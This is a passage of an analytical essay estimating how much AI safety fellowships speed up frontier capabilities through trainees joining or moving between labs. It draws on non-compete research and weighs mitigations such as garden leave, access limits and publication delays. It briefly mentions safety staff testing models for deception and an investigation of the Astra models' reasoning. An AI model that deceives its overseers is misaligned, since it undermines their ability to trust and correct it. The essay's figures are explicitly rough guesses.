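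Inventors who made these moves seem to have been less able to use what they knew. The technical overlap between an inventor and the new employer was 20% lower than in other moves between industries. Inventors who switched also produced less valuable patents afterwards than those who stayed, although the two groups had been very similar before. Mueller warns that this comparison can't prove the move caused the difference, because the inventors chose whether to go. Some people also waited for their non-compete to expire, so gaps between jobs grew longer.

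A lab researcher who couldn't join a competitor might likewise take a job at a bank or a drug company that uses AI. She might also go to a university or a safety charity, if her agreement didn't count them as competitors. Either move would keep her knowledge of her old lab's training methods away from its rivals.

Some of Michigan's inventors left the state instead. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that Michigan inventors became about 1.35 times as likely to emigrate after the 1985 reform, while inventors in states that still refused enforcement became less likely to. Those who left Michigan went mainly to states where courts wouldn't enforce non-competes, and the effect was strongest among inventors whose work others cited most. One engineer at an internet search company told the researchers that a rival had offered him a job in New York, then moved the job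 to California after his old employer threatened to sue.

When states loosen their non-compete laws, the best inventors seem to gather at the best firms. In *Worker Heterogeneity and the Effect of Non-Competes on Firm Performance*, He and Wintoki (2026) found that weaker enforcement raised productivity and profits at companies that depend on highly skilled staff, relative to other companies. Most of the gain went to companies that were already the most productive, and the more productive inventors moved towards them. If frontier labs work in the same way, free movement would concentrate the strongest researchers at the leading labs as well as help weaker labs catch up.

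### How much fewer job changes explain

Patents may fall after a law change for reasons other than inventors staying in their jobs. A start-up with a good idea may fail because it can't hire salespeople, or engineers may work less hard when no other company can try to hire them. Johnson and colleagues found that an average tightening of the law reduced new business openings in innovative industries by 3.1% and the jobs they created by 7%. Patents from start-ups fell about twice as much as patents from other companies.

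Inventors' job changes are hard to count because researchers see a move only when the inventor patents at a new employer. A law that reduces patenting therefore also hides some of the moves that still happen. To correct for this, Johnson and colleagues simulated moves by giving every inventor the same 8% chance of changing jobs each year, whatever the law, and checked how many of those moves would have shown up in patent records. That number fell after non-compete laws were tightened, because there were fewer patents. Subtracting this effect removed about two-thirds of the apparent fall in real moves, leaving a fall of 3.5%.

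That is small beside a 16% fall in patents. Johnson and colleagues also compared 19 technology fields and found that where the law reduced job changes by one extra percentage point, it reduced patents by roughly 0.9 points more. Applying that ratio to the average fall gives:

3.5% × 0.92 ≈ 3.2%

On this rough calculation, fewer moves by inventors explain about a fifth of the lost patents. The rest would have to come from the law's other effects, unless the 3.5% figure is too low. That figure is quite uncertain, and the true fall could be close to zero or about twice as large.

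The evidence that knowledge spread less is also weaker than the evidence that patenting fell. If job changes spread ideas, tighter laws should mainly reduce patents that build on other firms' knowledge. Johnson and colleagues compared patents that cited another American company's work with those that didn't. An average tightening reduced the first group by about 12% and the second by about 4%. This is the expected pattern, but over the full ten years the difference could easily be due to chance. It was clearer in the first five years, though its statistical significance was still borderline.

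### A second estimate

In *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, Reinmuth and Rockall (2024) studied the same question using 26 changes in state law between 1991 and 2016, 17 that tightened enforcement and nine that loosened it. They preferred a simple count of patents to one weighted by citations, because an inventor who can't change jobs may also be cited less, which would distort the weighted count.

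They began with Ohio, where the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that continued employment was enough compensation for signing a non-compete. Employers could then give existing staff enforceable agreements at almost no cost. Ohio's patenting fell below that of a synthetic Ohio built from states whose law hadn't changed. Patents for business software also fell sharply, so troubles in the car industry can't fully explain the decline. Among inventors of that software, moves within Ohio dropped well below moves across its borders, as one would expect if local non-competes were responsible.

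The table compares the two teams' results for a typical tightening across all the states they studied. It uses the newer figures from Reinmuth and Rockall's published summary of their work.

| Outcome | Johnson and colleagues | Reinmuth and Rockall |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 16–18% fewer, weighted by citations, over ten years | 14% fewer after five years |
| Inventors' job changes | 3.5% fewer | 31% fewer |
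| New businesses | 3.1% fewer in innovative industries | No clear change overall |
| Effect on other states | Fewer patents there too | Little sign of inventors moving there |

The two teams' estimates of the fall in patents are close, but their estimates of the fall in job changes differ by a factor of nine. A 31% fall in job changes would easily be large enough to explain all the lost patents. Reinmuth and Rockall measured the share of inventors who moved, which should reduce the problem of hidden moves but may not remove it. We can therefore conclude fairly safely that tighter laws reduced patenting, but any estimate of how many patents resulted from each job change is much less certain.

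The agreement about patents is also weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated studies would be. Both studies used the same government patent records and scored state laws with versions of the same index, so an error in the records or the index would affect both results.

Reinmuth and Rockall also report two findings relevant to AI. Patents fell by 32% in younger technology fields, including many in software, compared with 13% in older fields. At companies that had received venture capital, patents fell by 23% and the share of inventors changing jobs fell by 64%. Firms also began to cite their own patents more and other companies' patents less. Average productivity at public companies was about 6% lower after five years, and it fell after patents did, so companies were probably innovating less rather than just filing fewer patents.

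### The defence of non-competes

Some legal scholars think that evidence of this kind can't justify banning non-competes. They argue that the arrival of personal computers explains Silicon Valley's success better than employment law does. Boston's engineers also changed jobs and founded companies in the 1970s and 1980s, and the region later recovered and did very well in the life sciences. Californian companies also had other ways to hold on to people and secrets, such as lawsuits and pay that arrives only after years of service. In 2017 Google sued Uber over technology that a self-driving car engineer had allegedly taken with him, and the companies settled for about $245 million.

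These are good objections to Gilson's account of two regions. They matter much less to studies that compare the same state before and after a court ruling, because the ruling doesn't change existing regional differences, such as Boston's strength in biology.

The same scholars also criticised the statistical studies available by 2020 for weak methods and results. Johnson and colleagues, writing partly in reply, used every recorded change in the law instead of a few, tested whether patents reflected real innovation, and checked whether invention had simply moved between states. They answer much of the criticism, though the link from job changes to innovation remains the least certain part.

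The defenders have better evidence for their claim that non-competes encourage employers to invest in research and training. The 10.4% rise in research spending supports it. *The Impact of Noncompetes on Wages and Job Tenure* (Potter, Kurmann and Hobijn, 2026) also supports it, reporting that wages grew faster for highly educated workers after they signed non-competes, but slower for less educated workers. Employers may have trained the highly educated workers more once they expected to keep them. But employers may also be more likely to ask people with good prospects to sign.

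*Noncompete Agreements and Bargaining Power* (Gopal, Li and Rawling, 2026) describes a trade-off in which non-competes can encourage companies to invest in skills that are useful throughout an industry, but can also keep workers from the jobs where they would be most productive. Which effect is larger may vary by industry. Johnson and colleagues cite an earlier study of Texas and Florida in which stricter enforcement led companies to take on riskier research projects. In another study, of medical devices, stricter enforcement led companies to build on what they already knew and explore less.

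Legal scholars who defend non-competes want judges to keep deciding case by case what is reasonable. Reinmuth and Rockall accept that some level of enforcement might help innovation, but conclude that American states have generally enforced non-competes more strictly than that.

### Applying the results to frontier labs

Economists in this debate treat faster innovation as a benefit, but people worried about leakage want to avoid faster progress in AI capabilities. If free movement between employers speeds up invention, that is an economic argument for banning non-competes, but it also gives people who want more time to make AI safe a reason to regret that labs can't use them.

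Patents are a poor measure of how far a lab has advanced, because labs keep their best methods secret and, as Reinmuth and Rockall note, much software isn't eligible for a patent. The large fall in patenting in young technology fields suggests that the effect on AI could be above average, but that result covers many kinds of software and doesn't measure the effect on frontier models specifically.

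Money may also matter more in AI than in most of the industries behind these results, because a lab's progress depends heavily on computing power, which it can buy. If non-competes made a lab confident enough to spend more on training runs, the extra spending could offset more of the lost knowledge than it did for the average public company. Restricting job changes might then slow AI less than it slowed patenting, or even speed AI up.

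California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, already refuses to enforce non-competes, and the main estimates exclude the state. They measure what happens when courts elsewhere make changing jobs slightly harder or easier, so they don't show what one more job change adds where people can already move freely.

Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues studied Hawaii's 2015 ban on non-competes, which applied only to technology workers and is therefore a closer match for AI workers. After the ban, technology workers' job mobility rose by 11%, and pay for new hires rose by 4%. This supports the view that non-competes make technical staff less likely to change jobs, but Hawaii has no frontier lab, and the results cover mobility and pay, not inventions.

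The biggest obstacle to applying any of these numbers to the safety pipeline is scale. A court ruling changes what thousands of people can do at once, along with the plans of every company that might hire them, whereas a safety researcher who joins a rival lab changes only her own job. Dividing a 16% fall in patents by the number of job changes that didn't happen would attribute to each move the effects of failed start-ups, altered research budgets and lost competition for staff.

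Like the other evidence on what workers carry between employers, these results apply only when a trainee joins a second or later lab. They support the view that moves between labs can raise total progress as well as redistribute it. A rule restricting those moves would also limit the spread of safety knowledge that staff take with them.

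## How large the effect could be

Nobody has measured leakage, but a rough calculation can show which uncertainties matter most. Some of its inputs are counts and others are guesses, so the results are only illustrative. For the labour-supply channel:

days of acceleration per year = 365 × s × c × q × λ

- s is the number of trainees in capabilities work, as a share of that workforce.
- c is the fraction of them who add to the workforce, because they wouldn't otherwise be there and the lab wouldn't have hired someone equally good.
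- q is their productivity compared with the average.
- λ (lambda) is the percentage rise in the pace of progress when the number of researchers rises by 1%.

Clay's estimate that 4.5% of 647 safety fellows worked at frontier labs outside explicit safety teams gives 29 trainees. The Zeki Data count that Nolan reported gives a workforce of 20,900. That makes s about 0.14%. If c is 0.5, q is 1 and λ is 0.5, then:

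365 × 0.0014 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.13 days, or about three hours

So with these trainees, AI gets about three hours further in a year than it would have without them.

The two counts aren't closely comparable. The alumni count is older and may include policy and communications staff, whom Zeki leaves out, while Zeki's total includes safety researchers. If Clay found only a third to a half of the alumni, as he thinks, and those he missed are similar, the number at labs is about 60 to 90, and the result is six to nine hours.

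The staff count may also be too broad. Nolan writes that only a relatively small group has the experience to train and improve frontier models, and one supporter of recruiting capabilities researchers into safety guessed that fewer than 1,000 people make most of the progress. If five trainees belonged to a group of 1,000, the result would be 11 hours.

The value of c could be much lower than 0.5, or even negative. For the hypothetical programme that put ten trainees on capabilities teams but added only one worker to those teams overall, c is 0.1, which would reduce the base-case speed-up to 36 minutes a year. If the programme had left the teams with three fewer workers than they would otherwise have had, c would be −0.3, and the pipeline would slow AI by nearly two hours a year.

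### How much another researcher adds

Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the pace of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". If the pace of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ, and λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers would make progress about 41% faster.

Studies of other kinds of research mostly suggest a lower value. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many estimates and found an average of around 0.2. The figure tended to be higher in studies that measured research by the number of people doing it. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from 0.10 to 0.85, many based on patents or on data for whole countries. The base case would be 36 minutes at the bottom of that range and about five hours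 at the top. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that it is hard to choose good measures of research effort and results, which may explain some of the disagreement between estimates.

For AI labs, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests using spending to estimate how much each input adds to research. A lab that spends efficiently will get as much research from its last dollar of salaries as from its last dollar of computing power. In that case, increasing an input by 1% raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. Suppose a lab spends $300 million on researchers and $600 million on computing. Increasing both by 1% costs $9 million and yields 1% more research effort. Increasing only the researchers by 1% costs $3 million, so it yields about a third of a per cent more.

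Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of training costs in which the real share is also roughly a third. λ would then be at most about 0.33, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work, so the base case would be two hours or less. But if labs can't find enough good people, an extra researcher is worth more than her salary, and this method gives too low a figure.

These researchers mostly improve algorithms, which are only part of what makes AI more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in the length of task that AI can complete, and that more computing power accounts for the rest. Multiplying 0.33 by 0.46 gives a λ of about 0.15 for capabilities as a whole, which reduces the base case to just under an hour.

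A λ of 0.5 is therefore on the high side. Such numbers are also easy to take too seriously. One commenter on Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) saw no justification for the paper's figure for diminishing returns to extra researchers, and worried that readers would mistake a formal presentation for evidence.

### Whether labs are short of people or computing power

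An extra researcher adds little if she has to wait weeks for computing power to test her ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by looking at how computing power per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage change in computing power per employee when the relative price changes by 1%. People and computing power can largely replace each other if the elasticity is above 1, but a lab needs them in fixed proportions if it is near zero.

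The first version of the analysis gave 2.58, which fits the idea that researchers can make up for scarce computing power by designing better experiments. The second version accounted for larger models needing larger experiments, and gave a figure indistinguishable from zero. If the second figure is right and the labs lack computing power, λ is close to zero and the trainees hardly speed up AI. If the labs lack people instead, λ could be well above 0.5.

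The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four companies. They also assumed that every lab's research computing was always a third of its training computing, so the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed in their data. That is a serious problem for the second version, which is about those experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

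They suggest that an easy way to learn more is to ask lab managers how much more progress their labs would make with twice as many researchers and the same computing power. If the typical answer were 30%, λ would be about 0.38.

### Changing several inputs at once

The result can change enormously if several inputs are wrong in the same direction:

| Case | Trainees | c | q | λ | Acceleration per year |
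|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low values throughout | 29 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 minutes |
| Base case | 29 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 hours |
| Ten times as many trainees | 290 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 days |
| The same, but three are each worth 100 average researchers | 290 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.6 days |
| The same, with high c and λ | 290 | 1 | 2 | 0.85 | 8.7 days |

Having 290 trainees in capabilities work is plausible. Fellowships were expected to train about 2,300 people in 2026. If 4.5% of them went into capabilities work, that would be about 100 people. Three such years would be enough to reach 290, although the labs would also be growing.

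Adding up these figures over many years would exaggerate the effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If the workforce doubles, the same 29 people make up half as large a share of it. Ideas also get harder to find, so a lab that makes an easy discovery early has a harder one to make next.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more research effort, kept up indefinitely, eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient than they would otherwise be. They use an estimate that efficiency triples every year, which means it rises by 1% every 3.3 days. In the base case, the trainees add 0.07% to the research workforce. Even if they kept that share forever, their total effect would level off at about 0.07 × 3.3 = 0.23 days of progress, or five and a half hours.

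### One exceptional recruit

In the base case, a single trainee as productive as 100 average researchers would speed up AI by about ten and a half hours a year, while the other 28 trainees together would add about three hours. Anyone more productive than 28 average researchers combined would outweigh all the rest, so a survey that finds very few trainees in capabilities work could still miss most of the speedup.

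Pay suggests that labs value some people this highly. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes Meta offering researchers up to hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An offer of $200 million over four years would be $50 million a year, more than 140 times the $350,000 a junior engineer at a lab might earn. Some of that money presumably pays for the researcher's reputation, or for taking her from a rival, so the pay gap doesn't prove that she does 140 times as much research.

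Treating an exceptional researcher as equivalent to many ordinary ones may also be wrong. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In a standard economic model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. If no number of average researchers can replace such a person, even a q of 100 is too low.

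The right value of c for exceptional people is also unclear. A lab would struggle to replace them, which raises c, but they are more likely to have entered AI without a safety programme, which lowers it. Anthropic's founders, for example, were already building large models at OpenAI. The formula also omits the investment a founder can attract and the pressure they can put on rivals.

### Adding know-how carried between labs

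The knowledge-transfer channel needs a separate term, because it depends on how many trainees move between labs and what they know when they do. One way to write it is:

days per year = moves × gap between labs × share of the gap closed per move × share that advances the frontier × c

Suppose 10% of the 29 trainees change labs each year, which is about three moves. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so 90 days is a reasonable gap. If each person closes 1% of it, a tenth of that catching up advances the frontier, and c is again 0.5, then:

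3 × 90 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.14 days

This would roughly double the base case, to a little over six hours. But the two percentages in the middle are pure guesses, and if each person closed 5% of the gap, know-how would matter five times as much as labour. The gap isn't a strict limit on the benefit, since a leading lab can also learn from a weaker one. The effect could also be smaller, because these labs hire from each other constantly and someone else may bring the same knowledge a month later.

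### When AI systems do much of the research

AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, which could make an additional human researcher more or less valuable. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many necessary tasks. AI can do some, and people have to do the rest. The model also includes the amount of AI labour, which is how much work AI systems can do on their tasks.

Putting different values into the model's formula shows how much 1% more researchers would increase research output:

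| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour compared with human labour | Rise in output from 1% more people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 0.50% |
| 50% | 10 times as much | 0.81% |
| 90% | 10 times as much | 0.11% |
| 90% | 100 times as much | 0.34% |

When AI labour is plentiful but can do only half the tasks, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, so an additional researcher is worth a lot. When AI learns to do 90% of the tasks, all the existing researchers can concentrate on the remaining tenth, so an additional one matters much less. An additional researcher becomes more valuable again if AI labour keeps growing and those last tasks become the bottleneck. The percentages depend on how easily one task can make up for another, which Tadepalli takes from a different model, and they don't account for any shortage of computing power for experiments.

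Even if people in general become more valuable, a recent trainee may not. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might fall short on research "taste", roughly the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. A new fellow mostly writes code and runs experiments, which AI can increasingly do. Leakage would then depend even more on the few trainees who become research leaders.

Some people expect AI research to become self-sustaining, with progress accelerating even without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each extra point on an index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate that the recent figure was around 9% and probably rising. Tadepalli found self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations, but says the data are too poor to treat this as a probability.

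Even with such a feedback loop, the speedup would stay at three hours rather than grow to weeks. If AI progress depended only on how advanced AI already was, a lab that reached today's level three hours early would reach each later level three hours early too. But AI would progress far more in those three hours than it does in three hours now.

### Comparison with a six-week training delay

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. If leakage speeds up capabilities by three hours a year, it would take 16 to 24 years to cancel out that postponement. With ten times as many trainees, three of them exceptional, it would take about a year. In the highest case in the table, leakage would cancel out the effect of about three such delays every year.

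This comparison is only a guide to scale, because Lifland's figure comes from a detailed model of when particular capabilities will arrive, while the leakage formula covers only the average pace of progress.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment. Putting 100 people into the formula, with the other inputs unchanged, gives a slowdown of about ten and a half hours a year. This decision may therefore have offset more than three times the base-case leakage. The slowdown could be larger, since these people worked on the teams that do most to advance capabilities, or close to zero if Anthropic replaces them all.

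Rules about how labs use their models could matter far more than either. Lifland estimates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for capabilities research would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months.

### Weighing lost time against safety work

Bringing AI forward by even three hours a year could do more harm than good if the programmes achieved nothing for safety. One way to compare the harm with the benefit is to count the working time that safety researchers lose when AI arrives sooner. If there are 2,500 of them and each loses three hours (0.13 days), the field loses about 320 days, or slightly less than one researcher's year.

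About 80% of the alumni in the LinkedIn search, or roughly 520 people, worked in AI safety. Even if only a tenth of them would have done something else without the fellowships, the programmes added 52 safety researchers. In the highest case in the table, the field would lose about 60 researcher-years a year and gain about 520. These comparisons are weighted against the programmes, because they attribute only a tenth of the safety careers to the fellowships but half or all of the capabilities careers.

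But researcher-years are a poor common unit, because some safety work needs time more than people. Governments and the public would lose time too. The lost time would come just before dangerous systems arrive, when the safety field is probably at its largest and has the most realistic models to study, so a day then could be worth much more than a day now.

The extra safety work is just as hard to value. A researcher might find a way to detect deception that every lab adopts, spend years on something nobody uses, or invent a method that makes AI much easier to sell. If RLHF brought advanced AI forward by four to eight weeks, as one of Christiano's critics believed, it sped up AI more than two centuries of leakage would at the base-case rate. People who expect AI to cure diseases also may not see its earlier arrival as purely bad.

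In the base case, the programmes bring AI forward by about three and a half minutes a year for each safety researcher they add. Someone who thinks most safety research is useless, or mainly helps labs sell their products, could reasonably object even to that.

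## Ways to reduce the effect and what they cost

In the base case, an average trainee on a capabilities team speeds up AI by about six minutes a year. A burdensome safeguard could easily do more harm than that, especially if it makes it harder for safety researchers to do their work, change employers or warn the public. A safeguard is more likely to be worthwhile if it imposes little burden, affects the few people who matter most to capabilities, or would be a good idea anyway.

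### Non-competes and garden leave

Non-competes mainly limit the transfer of knowledge between employers. They don't stop a trainee from taking her first job at a lab, or a safety researcher from joining her own lab's pretraining team.

Employers in California can't use non-competes. Since 2024, state law has also voided them wherever the worker signed, though a company could still ask a foreign court to enforce one. Labs there try to keep people with money instead. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to license the technology of Noam Shazeer's start-up, Character.AI, and to hire him back, according to Business Insider's *The AI talent wars are heating up again* (2026). He announced his move to OpenAI less than two years later. OpenAI reportedly offered some staff bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra equity worth $20 million or more, to stop them joining Safe Superintelligence (Nolan,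 2025). Such offers may keep know-how inside one lab, but they also widen the pay gap between labs and safety charities.

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule that would have extended California's approach to the rest of the United States by banning almost all non-competes. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect. The FTC gave up on the ban in September 2025 but said it would still act "aggressively" against non-competes, according to *Rethinking non-compete clauses*, a guide by the law firm Hausfeld. The ban would have changed little at OpenAI or Anthropic, because both are based in California.

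Google DeepMind is based in London, and British courts enforce non-competes if the terms are reasonable. Nolan wrote that DeepMind was reportedly keeping some AI researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months, paying their normal salaries but giving them no work. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) says this particularly affected people on important projects such as Gemini. Some senior researchers faced a year of garden leave, a paid period after resignation when they may not start their new job.

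Google defended its terms as standard. According to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, called such agreements an "abuse of power" and said that DeepMind staff contacted him every week to ask how to get out of them. He was by then a vice president at Microsoft, which competes with DeepMind for staff.

In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure prediction system AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. One unnamed source told Business Insider that he had a year of garden leave. If so, his knowledge of DeepMind's plans will be a year old before he can use it at Anthropic. But two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him soon after, so a famous recruit may help a lab attract others before he has started work.

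### What a year's wait would save

Suppose a researcher's knowledge of her old lab's methods loses half its value every six months. Then:

share of value left after m months = 0.5^(m ÷ 6)

Know-how keeps about 71% of its value after three months and a quarter after a year. In the earlier rough calculation, about three trainees a year changed labs, and the know-how they carried sped up AI by 0.14 days. Making each of them wait a year would remove three-quarters of that speedup, or about two and a half hours.

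If there are 2,500 safety researchers, two and a half extra hours each adds up to about 260 days. So if the same rule kept even one safety researcher idle for a year, the field would lose more working time than it gained.

A rule covering all lab staff would delay far more than three job changes, and could slow AI much more. Studies of non-compete law suggest that restricting job changes reduces invention. But that is an argument for slowing AI in general, and the movement of people from safety programmes to capabilities work adds very little to that argument.

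### Safety researchers who want to leave

Non-competes and garden leave can also keep safety staff from moving to independent organisations. A non-compete normally covers only competitors, so it might let a researcher join METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, neither of which sells AI models. It could make it harder to join LawZero, which is developing its own AI systems. Garden leave is usually stricter because the researcher is still an employee and generally can't work for anyone else without permission. A DeepMind researcher hired by the Institute could spend a year working for neither organisation.

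The same rules delay capabilities researchers who have decided to move into safety. They also make threats to resign less effective at influencing a lab, since a manager has less to fear from losing an employee who can't work for a rival until next year.

A lab could avoid most of this harm by waiving the waiting period for people who join governments, universities or non-profits that don't train frontier models. It could still enforce the original waiting period for moves to other labs, so that researchers couldn't use a charity as a quick route to a rival. This would preserve most of the delay in spreading training methods and place very little burden on the lab.

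### Britain's plans for reform

The British government may shorten these waits for everyone. In 2023 the Conservative government said it would limit non-competes to three months, and rejected both a full ban and compulsory compensation for workers. It hadn't made the change by the July 2024 election, according to Lewis Silkin's *Options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025).

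The current government has reopened the question of whether to restrict non-compete clauses. Mishcon de Reya's *Non-compete reform back on the table* lists its options, which include a three-month limit, a longer limit for small employers, a ban like California's, a ban only for people paid below a certain salary, and that same ban combined with a three-month limit for people paid more. According to Blake Morgan's *Non-compete clauses in employment contracts under review*, the consultation ran until 18 February 2026, and any change will need an Act of Parliament.

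The government was still considering reform in August 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Non-compete reform* (2026), which focuses on financial services, reports that 86% of employers in the firm's survey opposed an outright ban, but 59% supported some kind of reform.

A salary threshold would almost certainly not affect frontier researchers, whose pay is far above it. A three-month limit would matter more, because in the example above, a researcher's knowledge would keep 71% of its value instead of 25%. But DeepMind could avoid a limit on non-competes by requiring longer notice and putting people on garden leave during it, unless the law covered that too.

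### Trade secrets and internal access

A company can sue over stolen trade secrets even in California. Axios reported that Apple is suing OpenAI and that more than 400 former Apple employees now work there. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. If that is true, secrets may have leaked in interviews, possibly from people who never changed employer.

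Lawsuits may deter engineers from copying files and recruiters from asking improper questions, and a court can order a researcher to return documents. Lawsuits can do much less about tacit knowledge, because a researcher who changes jobs still remembers things like which approaches failed. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments, and an ability to recruit other scientists.

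A lab can also limit what its staff learn. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see or discuss some of its most sensitive projects. This seems a good way to reduce what a safety researcher could take to a rival. Someone who tests finished models for deception may not need to know what mix of data they were trained on.

But other safety work needs details of training methods. In Korbak's investigation of the Astra models' written reasoning, for example, the cause of the problem could have been almost anywhere in their training. A lab that kept its safety staff away from training methods would make such investigations much slower. It could instead give access one project at a time and keep a record of who read what.

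It is unknown how much lawsuits or access limits reduce the flow of know-how between frontier labs. Labs would be reluctant to publish the records needed to find out.

### DeepMind's publication delay

DeepMind delays some sensitive papers by six months. This reduces knowledge spillovers, including those that speed up capabilities, because rivals can't copy a method they haven't read about, but it doesn't directly affect job changes. The leading American labs are close enough in capability that six months could matter if the method is good and nobody else finds it first.

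The delay came with a stricter internal review. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported that the review made it harder to publish work that might reveal commercially valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in Google's products. The review may reduce leakage of techniques, but withholding weaknesses mostly keeps outside safety researchers from learning about them. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing and to the wider research community.

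Zeki's researchers suspect that the policy also deterred people from joining DeepMind. Nolan reported that the lab made almost half of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but less than a fifth three years later. Current and former staff also blamed rivals' pay offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public, so the effect of the policy alone could be small.

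To limit leakage without hiding problems, a lab could withhold only papers that would help a rival train a more powerful model. Some papers would still be hard to judge, as the early work on learning from human preferences would have been.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Secrecy terms can stop people from criticising a company as well as protect its methods. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

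Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, and nobody can tell how many warnings the public missed.

In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many dangerous things a lab might do are legal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets as long as staff could still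 raise concerns about risks.

That compromise adds very little leakage, because a promise not to criticise OpenAI doesn't stop an engineer from telling her next employer how to train a model. A confidentiality agreement about training methods can still leave her free to say that a safety test was rushed. Criticism and confidential information sometimes overlap, for example when she can't explain a danger without describing the method that caused it. A confidential report to a regulator would deal with most of those cases.

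California has since partly done this with SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, which protects staff responsible for managing serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The law covers safety teams better than it covers a pretraining engineer who notices something alarming.

### Choosing and steering trainees

Training programmes can try to choose people who are unlikely to switch to capabilities work. In 2023 MATS tried to discourage applicants who simply wanted a career in AI, though it has since advertised more widely.

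It is unclear whether such screening works. Applicants can learn the answers a programme wants, and MATS found that application materials are poor predictors even of research performance. Strong commitment to safety can also lead people into capabilities work, as it did with Zarkesh, so a programme worried about leakage would need to ask applicants both how much they care about safety and what they think of working on capabilities at a responsible lab.

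Programmes can also choose which research topics to teach. Training a model on human preferences is more directly useful to a product team than most interpretability or theory. But recent trainees mostly offer a lab general skill in programming and running experiments, so changing the topic would reduce leakage only slightly. It could also keep people away from important problems.

Training people for other kinds of jobs would probably reduce the effect more. GovAI, Talos and IAPS mainly train people for policy work. Tarbell trains journalists and pays them a stipend while they work in newsrooms, which 80,000 Hours points out creates openings that didn't exist before. A fellow who has spent three months reporting on AI would be much less useful to a pretraining team than one who has spent that time training models. But the great majority of fellows still train as researchers.

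Anthropic's fellowship makes moves into capabilities work more likely, because some of its tracks teach skills that capabilities teams want and many of its fellows join the company. The fellowship may be good for Anthropic's safety teams, but a donor who wanted to minimise such moves would choose a different programme.

### Independent jobs and better pay

Some trainees might take capabilities jobs because they can't find safety jobs. More independent jobs would give them an alternative.

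A hundred jobs outside the labs at $150,000 each would cost $15 million a year in salaries, plus computing and other expenses. The salaries alone would equal about 1.5% of the $1 billion in AI grants that Coefficient Giving expected to direct in 2026. LawZero's government funding and some of BlueDot's grants already pay for work outside the labs.

80,000 Hours says that AI safety has many people early in their careers but few experienced managers, so a charity with enough money to hire ten new researchers may still have nobody to supervise them. Organisations also struggle to fill jobs running the training programmes. One round of the IAPS fellowship drew thousands of applications, while a job helping to run it attracted only a few qualified people. Most participants in Pathfinder, a Kairos fellowship for people who want to build university safety groups, have gone into research instead.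 Steering more trainees towards management and organising would help to create research jobs outside the labs, and these skills are less useful for pretraining.

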